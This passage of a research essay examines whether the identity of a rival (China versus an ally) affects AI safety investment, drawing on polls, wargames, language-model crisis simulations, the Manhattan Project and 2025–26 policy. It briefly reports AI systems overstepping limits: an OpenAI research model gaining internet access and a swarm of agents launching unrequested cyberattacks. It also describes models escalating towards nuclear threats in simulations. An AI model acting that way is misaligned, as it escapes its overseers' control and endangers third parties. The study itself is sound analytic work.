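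Polls about cooperation suggest that the partner's identity may matter too. In Gallup's 2025 survey, only 19 percent of Republicans wanted the United States to develop AI alone when the alternatives were working with a small group of close allies or a broad group of allies and friendly countries. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters, about 60 percent of Republicans preferred acting independently to coordinating with "other countries." Calling the partners allies may have made cooperation more attractive, but Gallup also offered two ways to cooperate and asked about developing the technology, which could also explain the difference.

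### Safety and innovation in seven countries

Cross-country evidence shows how the preference for safety varies with where people live, but not whether it depends on the rival's identity. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals and chose one from each pair. Each proposal combined a randomly chosen aim (safety or innovation), regulator (government or companies) and level (national or international). Because these features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one changed the chance that people chose a proposal.

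Across all seven countries, people chose safety-focused proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-focused ones. This was about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China the estimate was also positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

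These results are weak evidence that the Chinese public cares less about safety, or that China is a careless rival. Chinese respondents were among the most supportive of regulating AI at all, and Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on economic growth from technology. Public opinion under an authoritarian government is also an uncertain guide to how carefully the country's laboratories work.

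The proposals covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and respondents' preference for safety was about equally strong in all three. If thinking of an enemy made people much less interested in safety, that preference should have been weaker for warfare. But the questions did not specify an enemy, and it is unclear how many respondents had one in mind.

Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international AI rules to national ones. In the two leading AI powers, Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this pattern with trade and environmental policy, where public preferences also reflect a country's competitive position. Support for international rules could be weaker in the United States and China because they lead in AI, or because people in each country distrust the other. The survey can't separate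 these explanations, since the two leaders are also each other's main rival.

### From the public to decision-makers

Officials and executives differ from survey respondents in ways that could make them either more or less cautious. They see confidential information about rivals, they may have to answer for a disaster, and losing a race could end their careers. They also know more about which precautions cause delay. Most respondents had probably never thought about the choice before a pollster described it in a sentence or two.

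The available evidence suggests that polls of the general public overstate how much decision-makers prefer safety. Lundgren and Tallberg compared ordinary respondents with elites, defined as people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. Elites favoured safety over innovation less strongly than ordinary respondents did. They also more strongly preferred government regulation to self-regulation by companies, so they were not simply against rules. This group includes many doctors, lawyers and managers with no influence over AI, so the gap between the public and the people who run AI programmes could be larger, smaller or different in kind.

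American policy also shows that public opinion doesn't determine what governments do. Americans were among the respondents who most favoured safety, but Lundgren and Tallberg describe the American approach to AI as emphasising innovation and leadership by the market. President Trump and other politicians have argued that strict rules would help China. Voters who reject that argument in a poll may still vote on other issues, and a politician can ignore a large majority that doesn't care much. This could change, since 74 percent of voters in AIPI's 2026 poll expected AI to become a more important political issue.

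Public opinion has influenced decisions about technology and national security before. Singer's (2024) Oxford doctoral thesis gives the American effort to land on the moon as an example. In that race, the public feared falling behind a named adversary, the Soviet Union. For AI, the polls show that the public wants to lead but also wants rules, so a government could cite public opinion to support either a faster programme or a more careful one.

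Company executives have less reason to follow these polls, since the polls are about what rules the government should make and most executives don't face voters. A company that would accept strict rules for the whole industry might still shorten its own testing when a competitor is about to release a model, just as the firms in the economists' models race while wanting regulation. Researchers would have to ask the people who set release dates whether they would shorten testing more for a Chinese competitor than for an American one.

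## Wargames and simulations with language models

In a wargame, players run governments or companies and respond to one another as a crisis unfolds. Because organisers can run only a few games, some researchers use language models (AI systems such as ChatGPT that generate text) to play the states instead. The researchers can then repeat a crisis thousands of times and change a single word in its description. The drawback is that a model's portrayal of how China or North Korea behaves is based largely on what people have written about those countries.

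### Games with human players

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Four teams typically play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). In 2024 the game's developers published lessons from 43 games that facilitators had run over four years.

In most games, the companies end up racing each other. They emphasise safety when they talk to governments but often give it a low priority internally. The economists' models also predict a race between companies that feel no hostility, but those models don't include companies that misrepresent their priorities. The players' behaviour is a reason to doubt that companies can rely on each other's promises just because they share a government, since that government may not know how much they spend on safety.

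In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a world-transforming AI system. The game's developers say they have become more concerned about this over time, Axios reports. In the formal models of state races, a laggard can take risks only with its own technology, but in the game it can also attack the leader's. A leader that expects an attack may finish its system sooner or hide it, and either could reduce the time and outside scrutiny that safety work needs.

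It is hard to say how much the rival's identity contributes to these attacks, because a team playing China that attacked an American project would be responding to a rival that was both ahead and hostile.

The games often involve international agreements and the difficulty of keeping them. Cybersecurity also matters a great deal. Unexpected crises can dramatically change the course of a game, which makes the games instructive for players but hard to compare, because two games with different rivals may end differently for unrelated reasons.

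Facilitators also influence the results of role-playing games, because they decide whether an attack succeeds or an unsafe system causes a disaster. A facilitator who believes that races end badly may give reckless teams worse outcomes, and players who notice will become more careful. The published lessons rely on the experience of these same facilitators, so they are more useful for identifying what could happen than for estimating how often it would.

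RAND has since run AI games on a larger scale. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports hundreds of "Day After" simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. Girven writes in the centre's newsletter that RAND ran 52 sessions of nine crisis scenarios on one of its platforms, Infinite Potential, in about a year, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. Since each session lasts two hours, that is an average of about 13 players per session and six sessions per scenario.

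Two reports with the main title *Infinite Potential* describe games in which the players advise an American government. In the exercises described by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), someone playing the National Security Advisor leads participants through a crisis that is also a step towards a world transformed by AI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) summarise four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which the players form a committee of senior national security officials and recommend a response. Because all the players are on the American side, such games can show how officials respond to events abroad, but not how two rivals provoke or reassure each other.

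This format would still suit a test of rival identity, because the organisers write the foreign country's part. They could give half the sessions a briefing about a Chinese project and the other half the same briefing about a British one. Players in a session influence each other, so each session's joint decision would count as one observation. With 26 sessions per country, the organisers could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is over three times the bias towards compatriots in the 42-country experiment. But if every player wrote down a preferred testing delay before the discussion, the organisers would have about 350 independent answers per country, enough to detect an effect as small as that bias.

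**Running more sessions can't remove the bias from players' preconceptions.** People who attend a game about advanced AI have often heard that races lead to disaster. Some may show restraint because they think the game is meant to teach it, and others may race because they think real governments would. An American who plays China can act only on an American's idea of China, which may be as mistaken as the expectations of the American students in Kuroda and colleagues' experiment.

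### Language models as players

Rivera and colleagues published the first well-known study of language models acting as states in 2024. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe the study in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. A single model played eight invented nations, each with its own history and objectives. The game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack, and another model updated the state of the world at the end of each day. The researchers ran ten games for each setting.

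All five models tested tended to escalate to more hostile actions and build up arms. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and it was the only one not trained further on human ratings of its answers. These models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Each simulation also used copies of the same model for every nation, which is an odd way to represent rivals with different characters.

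Elbaum and Panter repeated the game without an initial crisis, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored every action from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack. At first the average score was 6.37. It fell to 2.76 when they added fewer than 50 words to an instruction of about 1,800 words, asking the model to think privately about how to reduce tension before it acted. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduced the average to 3.33.

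Elbaum and Panter take this as good news, since users can easily make models much less aggressive. It is less encouraging for anyone who wants to use models as stand-ins for governments. If one added sentence can cut escalation by more than half, a researcher who finds that models treat China and Britain differently must show that the difference holds under other wordings.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026) describes a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a fierce border dispute. League and Dawson argue that nobody yet knows what causes AI players to escalate. Invented names prevent a model from relying on the history of a real country, but Red and Blue are not quite neutral. In American wargames, Blue is traditionally one's own side and Red the enemy, so a model trained on text about such games may start with assumptions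 about how Red behaves.

Models also respond to what their opponents do. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Payne's simulated nuclear crisis, where models led opposing states, a threat was more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side give way. Human players in the experimental AI race likewise tended to respond to an opponent's unsafe move with one of their own. Neither study shows whether the same act provokes a stronger response when it comes from an enemy.

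### Models compared with people

Whether models can substitute for officials depends partly on whether they make the same choices as people. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with graduate students in four simulations that instructors had designed for teaching. One was a crisis in late 2025 over trade and Taiwan, with students playing the United States, China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Australia. In each round, each country's group of students made one economic, one security and one political decision, each from three to six options. The models received the same briefings and options.

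In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students in 25 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Random choices among three to six options would match 17 to 33 percent of the time, so by the second round the models were hardly better than chance at predicting the students' choices.

The disagreement between the models and the students may not be due entirely to the models. Solopova and colleagues had only 63 human decisions to compare in the first round and 45 in the second, across all the simulations. In the Taiwan crisis, for example, six countries made three decisions each, or 18 per round. Another group of students might have disagreed with the first just as much, and without one we can't tell how much agreement to expect even between people.

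The models and students agreed most in a simulated wildfire, where companies and agencies had to help with a disaster, less in the Taiwan crisis, and least in a contest over the Arctic. The models were therefore less like people when the actors were competing, as they would be in an AI race. Both models and students chose more severe actions in the second round.

The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to cooperation, stability and lower risk. But Jensen and colleagues cite a simulated conflict between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. A model may also give a peaceful reason for a hostile act, so researchers who study safety decisions should measure what the model chooses rather than rely on its explanation.

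### Changing the country's name

Jensen and colleagues' benchmark on nuclear weapons decisions comes closest to the ideal experiment in one respect, because it puts different real countries into otherwise identical situations. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about an unnamed "Actor A", and the researchers then filled in country names. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis, and the model recommends one of five responses: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version five times, with the options in random order.

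The main measure is how often a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack. The country's name affected this rate more than the choice of model or the researchers' description of the crisis.

| What changed | Effect on nuclear recommendations |
|---|---|
| The country receiving advice | From 10% for the United States to 31% for North Korea |
| The model giving advice | From 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM |
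| Added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike | From a fall of 1 point to a rise of 8, depending on the model |

North Korea accounts for much of the effect. Pakistan came second at 20 percent, so without North Korea the range would be only 10 percentage points. Nearly all of these recommendations were threats, and no model recommended a nuclear attack in 2 percent or more of its answers.

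The countries' rates didn't separate American allies from adversaries. France's rate was about the same as Russia's, and China's was just below Britain's. The models' recommendations also didn't follow the politics of the countries where they were developed. The two models that recommended nuclear options most often, GLM and DeepSeek, are Chinese, but so is the one that recommended them least often, ERNIE.

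A country's name also carries information about its policies. In a small follow-up that let models write their own recommendations, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack by a stronger enemy. Different advice for the two countries may therefore reflect their different situations, and Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences a bias.

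This experiment varied which country received advice but not which country it faced, so it can't show whether a model would recommend more caution when the rival was Britain than when it was China. It does suggest how a model might portray a rival. An American official who asked a model to play North Korea would probably face a more threatening opponent than one who asked the same model to play India, even if the two countries were in identical positions. The first official might then conclude that restraint was pointless.

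An earlier benchmark by Jensen and other researchers gave a different ranking. It covered 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and Elbaum and Panter report that the seven models tested were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. In the nuclear benchmark, the United States had the lowest rate. The two benchmarks used different models and allowed different actions, so the results don't contradict each other. Models may have learned that the United States often uses conventional force but rarely makes nuclear threats, which would fit both results. Models may portray the same country as reckless in one kind of decision and careful in another, so neither benchmark is a good guide to how they would portray its management of AI safety.

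Researchers can also look for bias by moving a crisis to another part of the world. Partly for this purpose, Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models and three regions. The main results are about differences between the models. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 ordered 0.9. An even split would leave ten simulations for each combination of model and region, enough to reveal only a large regional effect. A change of region is also harder to interpret than a change of name, because it can alter the neighbours and the military situation.

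The number of answers can make these experiments look more precise than they are. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers, but they treat the scenario as the unit of analysis, and only 76 scenarios involve nuclear crises. Asking a model the same question 10,000 times would measure its response to that question precisely but would reveal little about its responses to others. When a model was asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions, and for 24 percent the model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts but not in others.

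### From crises to safety spending

A government in a crisis decides whether to threaten or attack, while a government in an AI race must decide how much testing to do as a competitor catches up, usually with no attack in prospect. A state that is quick to threaten an enemy isn't necessarily careless about accidents with its own technology.

Two other parts of the nuclear benchmark are closer to an AI race. In one, a country without nuclear weapons decides whether to pursue them. Every model answered against pursuing them at least 99 percent of the time, and the country's name made no significant difference. This is weak evidence about whether identity matters in an arms race, because nearly uniform answers leave little room for the name to have an effect. The countries in these scenarios included South Africa, which did build nuclear weapons, so the models' answers look more like an approved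 view of what states should do than a prediction of what they would do.

In the other, a state decides whether to cooperate with an agreement that limits nuclear weapons. The country's name had a significant effect for every model, and cooperation rates ranged from 28 percent for GLM to 59 percent for ERNIE. But the only choices were to cooperate or not. When the researchers let models reject both options for a few of these questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A test with only two options would therefore miss an offer to slow down if a rival does and if inspectors can check, which is the kind of restraint that an AI race needs.

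Researchers could cheaply adapt this method to AI safety. They could give models several dozen versions of the briefing in the ideal experiment, naming Britain, China or no country as the rival, and check whether the effect of the name shrank as they added details about that rival. Testing every combination of name and details on people would take thousands of participants, so researchers could use the models' results to choose which combinations to test. However, a difference that appeared only in models might reflect their training and not how human decision-makers behave.

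Advice from models could also affect real decisions. Thunderforge, an American military project that Drinkall describes, uses language models to draft plans and run wargames. Its first users are to be the commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, whose officers plan for conflicts with Russia and China. If a model makes either country seem more reckless than the evidence warrants, a planner may see less reason to wait for further safety tests, whether or not a human expert would have made the same mistake.

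## What governments and companies have done

Governments and companies rarely see their rival change while everything else stays the same. The American atomic bomb project came close to an exception, because the competitor its founders feared dropped out of the race before the bomb was finished.

### The atomic bomb after Germany

Scientists who had fled Europe urged the American and British governments to work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one. The United States tested its first bomb on July 16, 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The project did not slow down when its leaders learned that Germany was far behind, which suggests that fear of a German bomb was not the only reason to hurry.

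British intelligence had concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large programme to build an atomic bomb. In November 1944, six months before Germany surrendered, an American mission called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg showing that German research was still at an early stage. Secrecy kept this evidence from most of the scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb.

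Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, did hear the news. He had started work on a bomb in 1939, hoping it would deter Hitler from using one. When the head of the British team told him in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and left on Christmas Eve. In a 1985 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Rotblat recalled why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers.

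Rotblat also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded the Soviet Union as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge in 1942, although it was then an American ally. So when Rotblat stopped seeing a rival in 1944, Groves still saw one in the Soviet Union.

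The Manhattan Project did not become noticeably more careful once Germany was no longer a rival. Its director, General Leslie Groves, wanted to test the bomb before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam on July 17, 1945. The team tested it on July 16 without warning people who lived nearby. Five days later the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, advised that any similar test should have no inhabitants within 150 miles. In August, after Japan had announced its surrender, the physicist Harry Daghlian received a fatal dose of radiation while working alone at night with a plutonium core. Louis Slotin died after an accident with the same core in May 1946, when no other country was about to get a bomb. Fear of a rival can't easily explain these two accidents, which may reflect habits that formed during the race and continued after it.

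Even so, identity may have mattered a great deal. Hostility to Germany could have decided whether the Manhattan Project began, even if it did little to sustain the work later. The United States also pooled its work with Britain's under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, but told its other main ally, the Soviet Union, nothing until Truman hinted at a new weapon at Potsdam. Identity can therefore affect whether a race happens, as well as how safely the competitors run it.

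### China in American safety policy

American officials often give competition with China as a reason to regulate AI lightly. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects many examples. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he rescinded an order by President Biden that had required AI companies to report basic safety information to the government. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's leading adviser on AI, said R1 proved Trump was right to rescind the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

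Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes that remark. But before Trump returned to office, Responsible Statecraft reported that he had already promised to repeal the order on his first day. R1 therefore served as a justification for a decision he had already made, though concern about China in general may still have influenced him.

In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan called for removing red tape and other barriers to innovation. It also recommended government investment in research on understanding and controlling AI systems, so the administration did not treat all safety work as a delay.

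Other officials have described trading safety directly for speed. Vice President Vance worried that if the United States paused for safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering the armed forces to adopt AI, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth accepts a safety-performance tradeoff more plainly than anyone else Arbel and Tokson quote, though he does not name a country in the words they quote.

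The argument that regulating AI would help China overtake the United States has a mixed record in legislatures. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. Congress did not enact the ban (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). In California, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models whether or not their uses were risky. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies.

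Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The defeat of the ban and the passage of SB 53 suggest she was exaggerating.

### How companies used the argument

Technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China since 2017, according to Transformer's article, which draws on a forthcoming study that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

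By 2025, companies were using the argument for many purposes. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Defence contractors also cited China when asking for larger military budgets.

Companies that name China as the rival ask for opposite policies. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States stays ahead, while Nvidia says the United States wins by selling its technology everywhere. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use them. At a conference covered by Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that selling such chips was "mortgaging our future". Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, disagreed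 and saw an opportunity to spread American technology.

The study is good evidence that naming a rival is useful in politics, but weaker evidence about safety inside the companies, because a company that would have tested its models just as briefly without a Chinese rival can still cite one when it opposes a testing law. Arbel and Tokson similarly say that a race can create real pressure or give laboratories "a convenient alibi". Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, one of the companies in this dispute.

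### The case that the threat is real

A threat can be real even if a company profits from it. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) describes a House committee hearing in April on Chinese efforts to steal American AI technology. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called advanced chip smuggling a pervasive threat. Arbel and Tokson, who oppose racing, report that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says three Chinese companies were using the models' answers to train their own models.

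The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) says Chinese developers closed the gap with substantial help from the Communist Party. The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop other countries from enforcing them. If so, China could do the same with an agreement to slow AI development.

Transformer points out that China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has not pooled the country's computing power for one large project. China may therefore be a serious competitor in using AI without racing to build superintelligence.

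Even if critics of China are right about theft, smuggling and broken promises, these are stronger reasons to improve security and inspections than to test less.

Rival identity has a clearer effect on export controls than on safety rules. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced chips that it lets close allies buy. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) offers an explanation based on China's political system rather than on how advanced China is. The Chinese state has great influence over private companies, and civilian and military industries are closely connected, so outsiders can't easily tell which products the army will use. Since the 1990s, American policy had been to allow exports for civilian purposes and refuse those that would help the Chinese military. As that distinction became harder to make, the United States moved towards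 restrictions on the whole country. Kot studied only one pair of countries, though, and the explanation is about who may buy chips, not how much testing a laboratory does.

### Rivals in the same country

Ferguson (2026) distinguishes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. In 2026, people inside the companies began asking for a way to slow both. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by more than a thousand employees, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

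The statement attributes the problem to pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and does not name China. Several signers also described a race without a particular enemy. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. But Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, saw an American-backed effort as vital to "the liberties of the free world", so some signers may well have had a particular kind of rival in mind.

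In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further. It gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Neither reason concerns the conduct of a foreign rival. Amodei blames commercial incentives for making such risks worse. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law.

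The proposals treat domestic and foreign rivals differently.

| Text | American rivals | China |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | No company can easily slow down alone | Not named, but no country can easily slow down alone |
| Amodei, September | Agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help | Try to coordinate, but take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously |
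| Amodei, November | Pass laws on risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators and speed | Coordinate on safety, keep export controls and stay ahead |

These essays include several of the ways a rival's identity can affect safety. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is a claim about the harm of losing to them. The warning about compliance concerns visibility and enforcement. Amodei also considers race position when he presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. An American company that proposes a common law for its American rivals and export controls for its Chinese ones could have any of these reasons, or could simply want to hold back foreign competitors.

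In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's reply to people who say that China makes a slowdown impossible. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He supports three bills on chip exports to protect that advantage.

This plan resembles the simple model with public information, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the laggard's enmity. Export controls increase the lead but may also increase the enmity. If they doubled the lead and raised the enmity by half, the leader could be a third safer. If they raised the enmity proportionally more than the lead, the leader would have to be less safe. The September essay asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the Chinese government's first response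 was not encouraging. It dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

People can also distrust a company rather than a country. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who felt compelled to join "the cruel arms race" because other companies would develop their models anyway. Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone, and especially did not want Anthropic to control it. Liu is one engineer and was writing about work and access to AI rather than safety tests, but the post suggests that people in China may see a particular American laboratory as the rival to fear.

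### Who backed a slowdown

Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). They supported a common limit even though they head companies that compete for the same customers and staff. The economists' models of racing firms predict this kind of support.

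Karpf is sceptical, noting that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A limit on speed could preserve the leader's position. This doesn't explain why competitors that were behind agreed, although they gave up little by agreeing in public.

The companies also disagree about enforcement. In November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to the second part of Parekh's *AI* (2026), they proposed no government role and no waiting period, whereas Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run. Being in the same country would help the companies little without an enforcer.

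Amodei argues that competition among American companies can also improve safety. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If this is right, a rival's identity affects safety through the labour market, because an American laboratory loses more staff to an American rival than to one in China. But Amodei's evidence comes from Anthropic's own recruiting. Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want a job there have a reason to praise its practices, and that a company racing to lead on safety also pushes others to race on capability.

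David Sacks objected to the proposed regulation. According to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told the two companies in September to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return. He thought liability for harm should keep companies careful, without a system of government approval. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him calling fears about AI a "panic". Axios reports that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

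Sacks had defended the 2025 repeal by asking whether China would accept the same limits. A voluntary slowdown by the two companies would delay the United States as much as a compulsory one, so his advice in September is hard to explain by fear of China alone. He may have meant it more as a challenge to the companies' sincerity than as a recommendation, but either way he objected to who would impose the limit.

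### Actual pauses and delays

Three recent decisions come closer than any of these statements to a measure of safety investment, because each cost a company time.

| Decision | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1, 2026 | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model to improve the next one | 14 days | To limit how fast AI speeds up its own development |
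| Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To put its proposals on pacing into practice |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the details of the pause, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives those of Anthropic's decisions. Neither company made its decision conditional on a rival doing the same. OpenAI paused because of an event in its own laboratory, while American and Chinese competitors were free to continue.

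An 11-day pause matters little when the nearest Chinese models are about eight months behind, but it could matter more against an American company that is almost level. If OpenAI had considered only how close its rivals were, the American ones should have been the greater obstacle to pausing. It paused anyway, perhaps because an AI system that escapes its restrictions could harm the company no matter which rival is second. OpenAI disclosed the pause about two months after it began, so the episode provides little evidence of how rivals respond when they see a competitor stop.

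Anthropic's delays are also hard to attribute to one cause. The company was ahead, which gave it room to slow down, and it had just proposed a law, which gave it a reason to show that it meant what it said. It had also recently sold shares to the public, and its share price rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the measures. If investors reward restraint, a company gives up less by delaying. The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. A company that is willing to wait longer if its rivals also wait behaves much as the economists' models predict.

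### China's precautions and contact between governments

China has AI safety rules, contrary to the picture of it as a rival without them. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public generative AI that could influence opinion. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangers. A government-backed framework from September 2025 lists loss of control among the risks of AI.

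These measures are only a rough guide to how careful Chinese laboratories are. The compulsory rules aim largely at political control of what AI systems produce, and they exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A company could therefore use a dangerous model internally without the assessment. Still, the Chinese government required a check before release while its companies were trying to catch up with American ones, so a race with the United States did not rule out every delay.

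American language about the race may also affect Chinese safety policy. Samm Sacks told Transformer about a Shanghai conference in the summer of 2025, just as the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how each country's language could give opponents of regulation in the other their best argument.

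Contact between the American and Chinese governments increased in 2026 but did not lead to a joint limit on AI. The two governments considered official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The two presidents gave AI little attention at their May summit in Beijing, according to the Washington Examiner. When President Xi visited the United States in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. Soon after the visit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star.

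A hotline is compatible with a refusal to cooperate more broadly, because neither country has to slow down to send a warning.

At about the same time, Trump announced the voluntary accord with six American companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The administration thus asked neither its own companies nor China for a binding limit. China's identity may partly explain why the administration treated the two differently, but it can't explain the absence of a binding limit, which applies to both.

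Bessent has taken a broader view of who counts as a rival. In a post that Transformer quotes, he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Taken literally, that includes allies such as Britain. He may not have meant it literally, since he was responding to a dispute about cooperation with China, but officials sometimes want their country to lead the world even without an adversary.

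Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

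The split does not follow the line between allies and adversaries. The United States and its main adversary, China, both stayed out of an agreement with two American allies, and among competing American companies, some signed and others did not. Race position fits the countries better, since the two leading AI powers both declined, and their publics were also less keen than others on international rules. It does not fit the companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field and signed. Because the promises are so loose, signing is also weak evidence of how much anyone will invest in safety.

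### What safety rules cost in speed

The argument that safety rules would let China win depends on how much those rules would delay development. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) estimates that mandatory testing before release would cost less than 0.5 percent of the upfront cost of training a powerful model. That share should fall as training becomes more expensive, because the cost of testing does not rise in proportion.

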